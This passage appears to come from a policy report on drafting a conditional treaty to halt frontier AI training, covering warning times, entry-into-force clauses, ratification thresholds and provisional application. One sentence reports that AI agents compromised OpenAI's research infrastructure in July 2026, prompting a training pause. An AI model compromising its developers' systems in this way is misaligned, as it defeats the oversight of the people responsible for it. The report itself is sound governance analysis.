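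Several forecasts from earlier in 2026 also predicted slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write. At that pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth in task length would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase one type of training as quickly. The November measurements do not show that slowdown yet.

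The slower forecasts have mostly done badly recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Applying the same correction to Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months gives a range from six months to three years, which is about as wide as the disagreement among the people quoted here.

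The forecasts also change faster than governments can ratify treaties. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. A government that starts ratifying a treaty because danger looks five years away may have a very different forecast before its legislature votes.

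### From a forecast to a warning time

A drafter can turn these trends into a warning time by choosing a trigger and a danger point on the same scale. Suppose the trigger is a model that completes tasks taking a person a month, and danger begins when models complete tasks taking a person a year. The time horizon must grow twelvefold between the two, which takes about 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the warning time is 13 months. At seven months per doubling, METR's estimate before its 2026 revision, it would have been 25 months.

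Nobody knows whether the danger starts when AI can complete year-long tasks. Kokotajlo estimated that automated coding would require a one-year horizon at 80% reliability, after previously estimating a three-year horizon. At the current rate, that revision alone shortens the expected wait by nearly six months, which is longer than some of the legal steps a treaty is meant to remove.

Faster AI progress shortens the warning time, and parliaments and inspectors do not speed up to match. A trigger set 18 months before danger at the old pace of progress leaves nine months if that pace doubles. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup at Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which would leave about 14 months or six.

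### Three cases on the same numbers

Suppose the warning time is nine months. The finding takes one month, and locating the chips takes four, about what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty allows for an inventory (120 days). The amount of legal work left depends on what governments did beforehand.

The legal figures below assume that governments treat the sign as a crisis. They include three months for negotiation, because experts needed four weeks after Chernobyl and had much more existing guidance to work from. They then include two to four months for ratification, as with the test ban and the UN Charter, and one month for a statute. The month for a statute is optimistic, since Congress did not pass the chemical weapons statute until the year after the Senate consented to the treaty. A ratified treaty still needs a decision to activate it, but this can take days.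 MIRI's draft gives its executive council 24 hours to seek consensus on an urgent change before a majority vote.

| Months needed | No treaty | Signed, not ratified | Ratified, with statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratification | 2–4 | 2–4 | 0 |
| Statute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Locating chips | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Activation delay** | **11–13** | **8–10** | **5** |
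| With 3 months' warning | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| With 9 months' warning | Too late | Borderline | In time |
| With 3 years' warning | In time | In time | In time |

With nine months' warning, whether a halt starts in time depends mainly on how much legal work remains. Without a treaty, that work takes up more than half of the delay. A ratified treaty removes it and leaves four months to spare, while a signed treaty might take effect just in time if ratification goes unusually well. A longer delay also means that models are more capable when training stops. If the length of tasks they can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models that can handle tasks of one work week when the warning comes would reach about two and a half weeks under the ratified treaty and 8 to 12 weeks without any treaty.

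Officials could save time by looking for chips while the legal work continues. If the two overlapped completely, the delay would be seven to nine months without a treaty and five to six with a signed but unratified one, almost as short as with a ratified treaty. But officials would need powers to search private data centres before the halt statute passed, and governments would have to admit foreign inspectors before the treaty bound them. So a statute that only lets officials find and record chips could be worth passing early, even in a country that is not ready to ratify.

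With three months' warning, a halt under the ratified treaty would come two months too late. Locating the chips accounts for four-fifths of the five-month delay, so further legal preparation would achieve almost nothing. If inspectors already knew where the chips were, the delay would fall to little more than the one month needed to make the finding.

Stopping training is quick once someone knows where it is happening and has the authority to stop it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then began a two-week pause in one stage of training on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was acting on its own computers, so it needed no treaty, search or court order.

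A later restriction at OpenAI shows why a halt that names only one model may achieve less than intended. In August the company limited work on Astra because of possible critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. The 2025 version of the conditional treaty, which pauses only the model that fails, would allow the same substitution.

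With an inventory in place, the finding becomes the slowest step, and one month may be too short for it. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to run a standard time-horizon evaluation. Its assessment at Anthropic took twelve weeks from start to publication, with the company's cooperation. An assessment that long by a treaty's technical body would use up almost all of a three-month warning, and a company facing a shutdown would probably cooperate less.

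With three years' warning, even a government with no treaty would finish with almost two years to spare if every step moved at crisis speed. At the ordinary pace of two to five years for ratification, a signed treaty would take 30 to 66 months to produce a halt, and most of that range exceeds three years. Governments with no text would need longer still. Many officials are also likely to doubt a sign that comes three years early, so governments may act least urgently in this case. A ratified treaty would still take five months, provided someone is willing to make the finding.

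The response to recent events gives little reason to assume that governments would act quickly. When several company leaders called for slower AI development in September, President Trump was not interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", although Singer thought its position could change if Chinese companies saw similar dangers in their own models.

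The table also treats all countries as one. Each has its own courts, companies and chips, and the halt is complete only when the slowest essential party has stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China took six months longer than the United States to stop, that company could catch up in the meantime.

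### If no clear sign comes

A conditional treaty is useless if there is no warning. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps now that would allow a shutdown later. MIRI considers the situation already out of hand and is "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, similarly warned in TIME in 2023 that the key thresholds beyond human intelligence might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross them without noticing.

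In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" suggests a different objection, that there may be plenty of warning signs but governments may get used to them. The swarm incident led one company to pause part of its training and another's chief executive to ask for slower progress, but neither the US nor the Chinese government ordered a halt.

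Defenders of a conditional treaty can reply that the trigger can be an early indicator, such as a task length or the speed at which AI improves AI, rather than a disaster or an obvious loss of control. Jon Truby has proposed a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. In the task-length example above, moving the trigger from month-long to week-long tasks would add about two doublings, or seven to eight months, of warning, which is more than enough time to locate the chips. But models already complete week-long tasks, so the halt would start on the day the treaty entered into force.

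Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) criticises an American bill on similar grounds. The bill would ban AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and its own sponsors say that AI already in use has them. This may not bother anyone who wants an immediate ban, but it is a serious problem for a conditional treaty because sceptical governments would lose their reason to sign.

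Early indicators can also be hard to read. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If a treaty had set its trigger at two, companies and governments could have spent months arguing over whether it had been reached.

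METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. An early indicator is supposed to appear before the danger does. But an official who relied on one to shut down an industry would have to defend the order in court while the government's own experts testified that the current risk was low.

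Who takes the measurement also matters. OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that judged whether a model had reached such a threshold. A treaty that relied on companies' own findings could lose its warning system if a company reorganised.

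A drafter can avoid some of these problems by using two triggers. An early indicator would start the cheap and reversible work, such as counting chips, placing inspectors and sharing evidence, and a later one would start the halt. On the table's figures, the halt itself would take about a month if the early indicator came at least four months before the later one. Sceptical governments would probably accept this arrangement more easily than an early shutdown, and a false alarm from the early indicator would do little harm.

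Even two triggers would not help if a company made a sudden advance between evaluations and nobody outside the company noticed. Only a limit already in force could stop that training run, which is why MIRI wants one now. Whether the risk is large enough to justify the drawbacks of imposing a limit now depends mainly on how smoothly capabilities grow. Current measurements cannot settle the question because they lag behind the newest models and cover judgement poorly.

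## Writing the entry-into-force clause

In the nine-month example above, a ratified treaty stops training in time because it is already in force when the warning comes. Whether a treaty is in force by then depends on a condition set out in a few lines near the end of its text. These lines are part of what lawyers call the final clauses, which also set out how to amend the treaty and how to leave it.

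### The default rules

Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets drafters choose how and when a treaty enters into force. If they choose nothing, the default rule requires the consent of every negotiating state, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. Any one of those states could then block the treaty by withholding its consent.

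The clauses on signature, ratification and the depositary are needed before the treaty is in force, so Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes them apply from the time its text is adopted. This exception covers only matters that must arise before entry into force, so it would not give inspectors access to data centres.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places an interim duty on signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The same duty binds a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to take effect, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention does not define undue delay.

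Ordinary training before the trigger would hardly breach the Article 18 duty. The duty probably applies more strongly to acts that would make a later halt impossible, such as scattering chips among secret sites or destroying the records of who bought them.

It can also be unclear whether the Article 18 duty still exists. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lawyers could argue either way about whether Article 18 still forbade an American test explosion, because the Senate's vote did not clearly settle whether the country intended to join.

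### Late entry and early entry

A drafter can make a halt dormant in two ways, both permitted by Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. With late entry, governments ratify now, but the whole treaty enters into force only when the trigger is met. With early entry, the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified, but the duty to halt applies only when the trigger is met. NATO's founding treaty is an example of early entry, because it is already in force but its Article 5 duty to assist an ally applies only after an armed attack.

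A treaty that enters into force only at the trigger is easier for a sceptical government to accept, because until then the government pays no contributions, admits no inspectors and asks nothing of its companies. But a state can take back its consent much more easily before a treaty is in force. Russia ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia needed only a domestic law to do this. Otherwise it would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

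A state that had ratified a late-entry halt treaty could do the same at any time before the trigger, including in the weeks when evidence of danger mounted and a halt began to look expensive. After several years without a trigger, it could also argue that entry into force had been unduly delayed and that even its interim duty had lapsed.

Late entry also leaves nobody to declare the trigger met, because the treaty's council does not exist yet. Drafters could give the decision to an existing body, but the usual depositary, the UN Secretary-General, has no staff for judging AI evaluations. Whoever decided, a government that disputed the evidence could claim that the treaty had never entered into force.

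The biggest drawback of bringing the treaty into force only at the trigger is probably delay. Both MIRI drafts allow 120 days from entry into force for registering chips, so that period would start on the day of the trigger. If the treaty entered into force earlier, parties could have finished the register by then, which would save about four months.

Scher and colleagues expect the biggest sites to be monitored much sooner than that. Their timetable covers clusters with more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. But they assume that national authorities have been tracking large clusters before the agreement takes effect, which a treaty that enters into force late would not require.

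### What a preparatory commission can and cannot do

Governments could try to make up for a treaty's late entry into force by setting up a temporary agency, as they did for the test ban. Signatories created a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, and it has since built a large monitoring system. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, a yearly budget of about $139 million and 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

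Its funding is less secure than it appears from those figures. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 95% of the dollar portion and 93% of the euro portion a year earlier. It has also had little practice at inspection. The full field exercise planned for Namibia in 2026 was to be the first since 2014.

The treaty has ways to investigate a disputed claim, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, as the commission's head, Robert Floyd, pointed out during a dispute in February 2026. The United States had accused China of carrying out a concealed nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China denied it. According to statements reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but they were too weak to identify. A Norwegian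 seismology institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

A temporary AI agency would meet this problem sooner, since it would have no equivalent of a seismic network to fall back on.

| On the day of activation | Late entry | Late entry with a preparatory commission | Early entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Revocable until that day | Revocable until that day | Binding, and leaving takes notice |
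| Agency | None | Temporary secretariat | Established |
| Budget | None | Signatories' contributions | Parties' contributions |
| Inspectors | None | Trained, but new to the sites | Already visiting sites |
| Chip register | Starts that day | Voluntary reports | Complete, if parties have complied |

Early entry costs money for years and may never lead to a halt, but it is the better design for any government that takes the halt seriously. Some states could apply parts of the treaty provisionally while they wait for others to ratify.

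The treaty should say that the article containing the halt "applies" from the date of activation, not that it "enters into force" then, because a reluctant party could otherwise claim that its consent to that article was still pending. The text should also set no waiting period between the trigger and the halt. A 180-day wait, as in the test ban treaty, does little harm between the last ratification and an early entry into force, but after a trigger it would give companies six months to finish the training runs that the treaty was meant to stop.

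### How many ratifications, and whose

An early-entry treaty still needs a condition for entry into force, and a simple number of ratifications is the easiest to meet. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes that the treaty enter into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it, the lowest threshold a multilateral treaty can set. Under that rule, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have taken effect in May 1997 for Fiji and Qatar, the first two states to ratify it.

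A low number of required ratifications at least gets an agency started. But a country with frontier developers would be reluctant to join early, since it would be promising to halt when its rivals had made no such promise.

At the other extreme, the test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. Its drafters chose the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that had formally participated in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. This gave Peru and Bangladesh the same veto as the United States. Twenty-six of the 44 had ratified by the end of 1999, and the most recent to do so was Indonesia, in February 2012. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification.

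Besides the United States, China and Russia, the missing states are Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Each holdout can cite another's failure to ratify, as Russia did. The treaty lets the states that have ratified hold conferences on speeding up its entry into force, and they had held fourteen by September 2025. At these conferences they can urge the missing states to ratify, but the treaty gives them no power to drop a state from the list.

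Climate treaties have made entry into force depend on ratification by countries responsible for a set share of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, so once it refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia's 17%. This gave Russia a veto, although the drafters had not named it in the clause. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Paris Agreement kept the 55% threshold but counted the emissions of all countries. No country accounted for more than 45%, so none could block the agreement alone.

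The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, dealt with holdouts by allowing waivers. Its standard conditions for entry into force included ratification by every state in the region, but a state could waive them for itself when it ratified and be bound at once. By April 1969, eleven states had done so, enough to set up the treaty's agency. The weakness was that a state could also ratify without waiving the conditions, as Brazil did in 1968. The treaty did not bind Brazil until 1994.

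Two governments can bring a treaty into force by exchanging their instruments of ratification, as the United States and Russia did for New START in February 2011. The exchange binds both at the same moment, which suits rivals who each refuse to go first. But either can still prevent the exchange. START II, a nuclear arms treaty the same two countries signed in 1993, never took effect because Russia's parliament attached conditions that the United States did not meet.

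### A threshold based on compute

An AI treaty could copy the climate treaties and require ratification by states with a given share of the world's AI compute. Estimates of these shares are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, put about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China in early 2025. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and the shares have probably changed since. With the remaining 10% spread among other countries, the vetoes would be distributed as follows.

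| Share of compute required | States that could block it alone | Could it take effect without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | United States | Yes, with the United States alone |
| 80% | United States | Yes, with the United States and half the others |
| 88% | United States and China | No |
| 95% | United States and China | No, and it would also need half the others |

The Paris figure of 55% would be a bad choice because the United States could then bring the treaty into force by itself while China stayed outside. The threshold must be above 85% to make China's ratification essential, and no higher than 90% if the two countries are to be able to bring the treaty into force without anyone else.

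That leaves a range of five percentage points, and the shares are not measured precisely enough to be sure that a threshold falls within it. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If China's share were really 10% and other countries held 15%, a treaty with an 88% threshold could take effect without China. Drafters would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the share of the United States or of the host country. They could settle these questions by fixing the shares in an annex, as the test ban's drafters did by using particular editions of the reactor lists, but the annex would soon be out of date.

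Naming the United States and China achieves the same result as a compute-share threshold without measuring compute. A compute share is more useful as an additional condition for other countries. For example, if drafters worried about companies moving abroad, the treaty could require ratification by both named states and by countries with half of the remaining compute. But each added condition gives other countries a chance to delay the treaty, so it may be better to let them join later.

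A clause that combines the better parts of these models might read:

> This Treaty shall enter into force on the tenth day after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have deposited instruments of ratification. When ratifying, any State may declare that the Treaty, except Article [halt], applies at once between it and other States making the same declaration. Article [halt] shall apply from the moment the Council notifies the Parties of its finding under Annex A.

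The second sentence, which borrows from Tlatelolco, would let willing countries set up the agency and train inspectors while the United States and China were still deciding, without any of them promising to halt alone. The American and Chinese vetoes would remain however the clause was drafted, because a halt that excluded either country would achieve little.

### What the AI drafts provide

Miotti's draft, which some later papers credit to Miotti and Wasil, has a complete set of final clauses. It is open to signature by all states, requires ratification and makes the UN Secretary-General the depositary. States that join after entry into force are bound 30 days after they deposit their instruments. The drafting is sound, but any two states can bring the treaty into force, so it could be in force for years without covering any frontier developer.

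MIRI's two versions have the opposite problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has fifteen articles but no entry-into-force clause, and neither does the later version by Scher and colleagues, which ends with articles on revision and withdrawal. Yet both count deadlines from entry into force, including the 120 days for registering chips and the three years until the first review conference. The date also determines which limit applies to a model. Further training of a model created before entry into force counts as post-training, which the drafts cap at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model.

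If governments adopted either MIRI text as it stands, Article 24's default would apply. If only the United States and China negotiated the treaty, this would work much like a bilateral exchange. If 150 countries took part, any one of them could block entry into force by withholding consent, and the treaty would be harder to bring into force than the test ban. MIRI presents both texts as illustrations, and the *Tentative Draft* warns that its writers are not well versed in international law. The gap is easy to fill, but someone has to notice it before a conference hurriedly adopts the text in a crisis.

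The final articles of all three drafts also omit any rule on reservations, which are statements a state makes to exclude or change a provision as it applies to itself. The Vienna Convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, so a state could hardly exclude the halt altogether. But it might still exclude military models or surprise inspections and claim that this was compatible. The test ban treaty allows no reservations to its articles, and a halt treaty should do the same.

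The drafts do cover withdrawal, which matters more for a dormant duty than for an active one, because a party may see the trigger coming and leave before the duty takes effect. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and MIRI's requires twelve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four. He reasons that parties should be able to leave before a country outside the agreement could finish building a new frontier data centre, and the fastest one so far took about four months.

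Finke is considering a limit that already applies, but four months' notice is too short for a dormant halt. With nine months' warning, a party that gave notice at the first sign could train without limit for the last five. Twelve months' notice would bind it for the whole period. MIRI goes further by requiring a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this condition.

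Drafters should also decide what happens to the remaining parties if one withdraws. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force. If the United States left, the others would still be bound to halt unless the text provided otherwise.

### Changing the numbers without ratifying again

A halt treaty could lie dormant for years while its technical limits go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a compute threshold left unchanged for three years would permit models that would have needed about 27 times as much computing when the treaty was signed. Tests also go out of date. METR's older tasks did, and a trigger based on those tasks would have needed a new measure.

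The default rules for amending a treaty are far too slow for a training halt. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, which usually means another round of ratification. Several treaties avoid this by having states consent in advance to a quicker procedure for technical changes.

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats a party's silence as consent. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most changes to the technical rules take effect unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up half of world tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound by the change. Governments adopted this method because changes to the 1960 version had needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and had stalled.

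The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new ratification. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limits, which the protocol calls adjustments, bind every party after six months, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment and ratification.

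| Procedure | Agreement needed | Who is bound | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at sea, technical rules | No objection from a third of parties or half of tonnage | All except objectors | Usually 18 months or more |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two-thirds vote with both majorities | All parties | Six months after notice |
| Test ban, technical changes | No objection within 90 days, or else a conference decision | All parties | Up to about a year without objections |
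| MIRI, *Tentative Draft* | Director-General, then a council majority after 30 days | All parties | Immediate |
| MIRI, Scher and colleagues | Director-General, then every council member after 30 days | All parties | Immediate |

Only MIRI's procedures are fast enough for a short warning. In both versions, the head of the treaty's technical body can change compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. One official could therefore in effect halt new frontier training for a month, the same time allowed earlier for making a finding, by lowering the threshold far enough. A conditional treaty could explicitly include this power as a temporary stop while experts examine the evidence.

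The two versions differ over who can end such a stop. In the *Tentative Draft*, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting decides, so as few as six countries could extend the change over American and Chinese objections. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the United States and China and let either country veto the change at any time. The fifteen-member version makes it harder for a government to shield its own companies, but neither the United States nor China is likely to ratify it.

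Scher and colleagues also let the council amend the main text by consensus. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the duties of every other party, which would have no vote and could only leave. Miotti's draft, by contrast, specifies too little. Its parties would review the compute threshold every year, but the draft has no voting rule and does not state when a new figure would become binding. It leaves later adjustments to an agency that the parties have yet to negotiate.

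A quick procedure should cover only what needs frequent changes, such as test methods and compute figures, and not the duty to halt or the identity of the body that can activate it. Drafters could also write a range into the treaty, for example by letting the council set the threshold anywhere between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Legislatures would then have approved the lowest figure along with the treaty, which should make later changes easier to defend. Some national courts may still refuse to enforce a number set abroad.

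## Applying the treaty before it is in force

A government that has signed a halt treaty but not ratified it could still need four months after a warning just to find the chips. Inspectors could do that work earlier if the signatories let them in. International law allows this through provisional application, in which states carry out a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force.

### What the law allows

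Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) fills in much of the detail. The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that clarifies and develops international law. Its guide is not binding, but most of it restates existing rules.

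States must first agree to apply the treaty early. The simplest method is a clause in the treaty itself, which can cover every signatory or let each one opt in or out. Without such a clause, states can make a separate agreement. Members of the Council of Europe did this in 2009, when only Russia had yet to ratify a protocol reforming the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement, reprinted in the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), let each government opt in by declaration and applied the reforms only to those that did.

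Provisional application can begin quickly. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it two days later, although the European Parliament did not approve it until the following April.

From the agreed date, the state has a binding duty to carry out the provisions in good faith. If it breaches them, it is internationally responsible, as it would be for breaching any other international obligation, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. It also cannot escape the duty by arguing that its minister had no authority to agree, unless the minister manifestly broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance.

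A state can leave a treaty it is applying provisionally much more easily than one in force. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, it can end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered requiring a period of notice but decided against it, so in some cases the exit can take effect as soon as the others receive the message. Rights and duties that have already arisen normally survive.

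States can also agree to apply a treaty only as far as their domestic law permits. Several European trade agreements do this with phrases such as "if its constitutional requirements permit". This reassures a cautious government but can leave its partners unsure what it has accepted.

### Syria's thirty days

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would not bind it for another thirty days. Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then.

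The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, acted within those thirty days. On 27 September its executive council adopted *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), which gave Syria seven days to supplement an earlier declaration with a list of its chemicals, munitions and sites, including the sites' exact coordinates. Syria also had to let inspectors into any site in the country and appoint an official with enough authority to see the decision carried out. Inspections had to start by 1 October, and if the OPCW's head reported a delay, the council would meet within 24 hours.

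When the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, about 60 experts were already at work there, according to Naharnet's *U.N. Frets over Syria Deadlines as Treaty Takes Effect*. Syria met the 1 November deadline for destroying its declared production equipment. In its first weeks, a halt treaty would similarly need an inventory, access for inspectors and a named official to call.

But the OPCW already had inspectors, procedures and a treaty that almost every other country had joined. The United States and Russia had agreed on a joint plan, and Syria was trying to avoid being bombed. A new AI agency would probably have none of these advantages. Acting quickly also did not ensure that Syria was honest, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

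The legal basis was weak too. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. Syria announced that it would apply the convention. No party objected, but under the International Law Commission's later guide, the other states must expressly accept such a declaration. The OPCW council also said that its decision set no precedent, and the OPCW (2013) report of the meeting still listed Syria as "a State not Party". A halt treaty should contain a clause on provisional application, since a government that wanted to avoid its duties could exploit any doubt about whether they had begun.

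### What Yukos cost Russia

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, is the best evidence that provisional duties are binding. Russia signed it in December 1994 but never ratified it. Article 45 required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that doing so was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations".

Between 2003 and 2006, Russian authorities imposed huge tax demands on the oil company Yukos and auctioned off its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt. Three companies that had owned most of its shares took Russia to arbitration under the treaty. In 2014 the arbitrators awarded them about $50 billion.

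Russia had already left by then. It gave notice in August 2009, which ended provisional application after sixty days (Voon and Mitchell, 2018, *Ending International Investment Agreements*). But another clause protected investments made before the exit for another twenty years. Russia could have opted out of that clause but did not, so it can face claims over those investments until October 2029.

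The arbitrators and the Dutch courts disagreed about the exception for domestic law. The arbitrators treated it as all or nothing, and held that Russia had to apply the entire treaty because Russian law allowed provisional application in general. In 2016 a Dutch district court tested the arbitration clause separately, found no basis for it in Russian law and set the awards aside. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020, and Russia's loss on this point became final in 2021, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021).

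The Supreme Court's reading fell between the two. According to De Brauw's *Supreme Court confirms Tribunal's jurisdiction in Yukos case* (2021), written by the shareholders' own lawyers, a state may decline to apply individual provisions that conflict with its law, but not provisions that merely have no counterpart in it. If a halt treaty used the same wording, a government could probably refuse to admit inspectors if a statute forbade companies to show foreigners their data centres, but it could not refuse merely because it had no statute on inspections.

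Russia's last Dutch appeal, over alleged fraud in the arbitration, failed on 17 October 2025. The court called this "a definitive end" to the dispute in the Netherlands (AP, 2025). By then Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). In March 2026, the High Court of England and Wales ruled in *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026) that the shareholders could enforce the damages and interest in England, but not yet their legal costs.

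Russia has appealed against that ruling as well. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports that an American enforcement suit may have to wait for a parallel case.

A government that broke its provisional duties under a halt treaty would be unlikely to face a bill this large. The Energy Charter Treaty let private investors bring claims, and courts in many countries can enforce the resulting awards. A treaty on AI training would normally create duties only between states. Litigation would also be too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months, since the final Dutch ruling came eleven years after the award.

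### Forty-seven years of temporary trade rules

The longest-running example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for most world trade after the Second World War. Eight governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, began applying it provisionally in January 1948, expecting a permanent trade organisation to follow soon. The US Congress never approved that organisation's charter, and GATT remained provisional until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

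Governments could join GATT quickly because they had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. This let them keep old laws that broke the rules. For decades the United States imposed duties on some subsidised imports without first showing, as GATT required, that the imports had harmed an American industry.

Any member could leave on sixty days' notice. Only four did, all by 1953, and membership eventually passed 120. Easy exit caused little trouble because a country that left risked losing the lower tariffs its exporters enjoyed. A halt treaty would have to offer a comparable benefit from the start. The best candidate is probably information, because each government would learn how many advanced chips its rival has and where they are, and would lose access to that information if it left.

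GATT also shows how applying a treaty provisionally can reduce the pressure to ratify it. Once the provisional arrangement worked well enough, governments had little reason to replace it. With a halt treaty, they might settle into counting chips and exchanging incident reports while indefinitely postponing a vote on the duty to stop training.

### Early application in arms control

The United States and Russia used provisional application much more cautiously in New START. The treaty's protocol listed the provisions that both countries would apply from signature, which were mostly preparatory and administrative. The limits on weapons and the on-site inspections had to wait for ratification. The previous treaty had expired in December 2009, so American inspectors were absent from Russian missile bases for about sixteen months, until April 2011. If a halt treaty divided its provisions the same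 way, its inspections would also have to wait for Senate approval.

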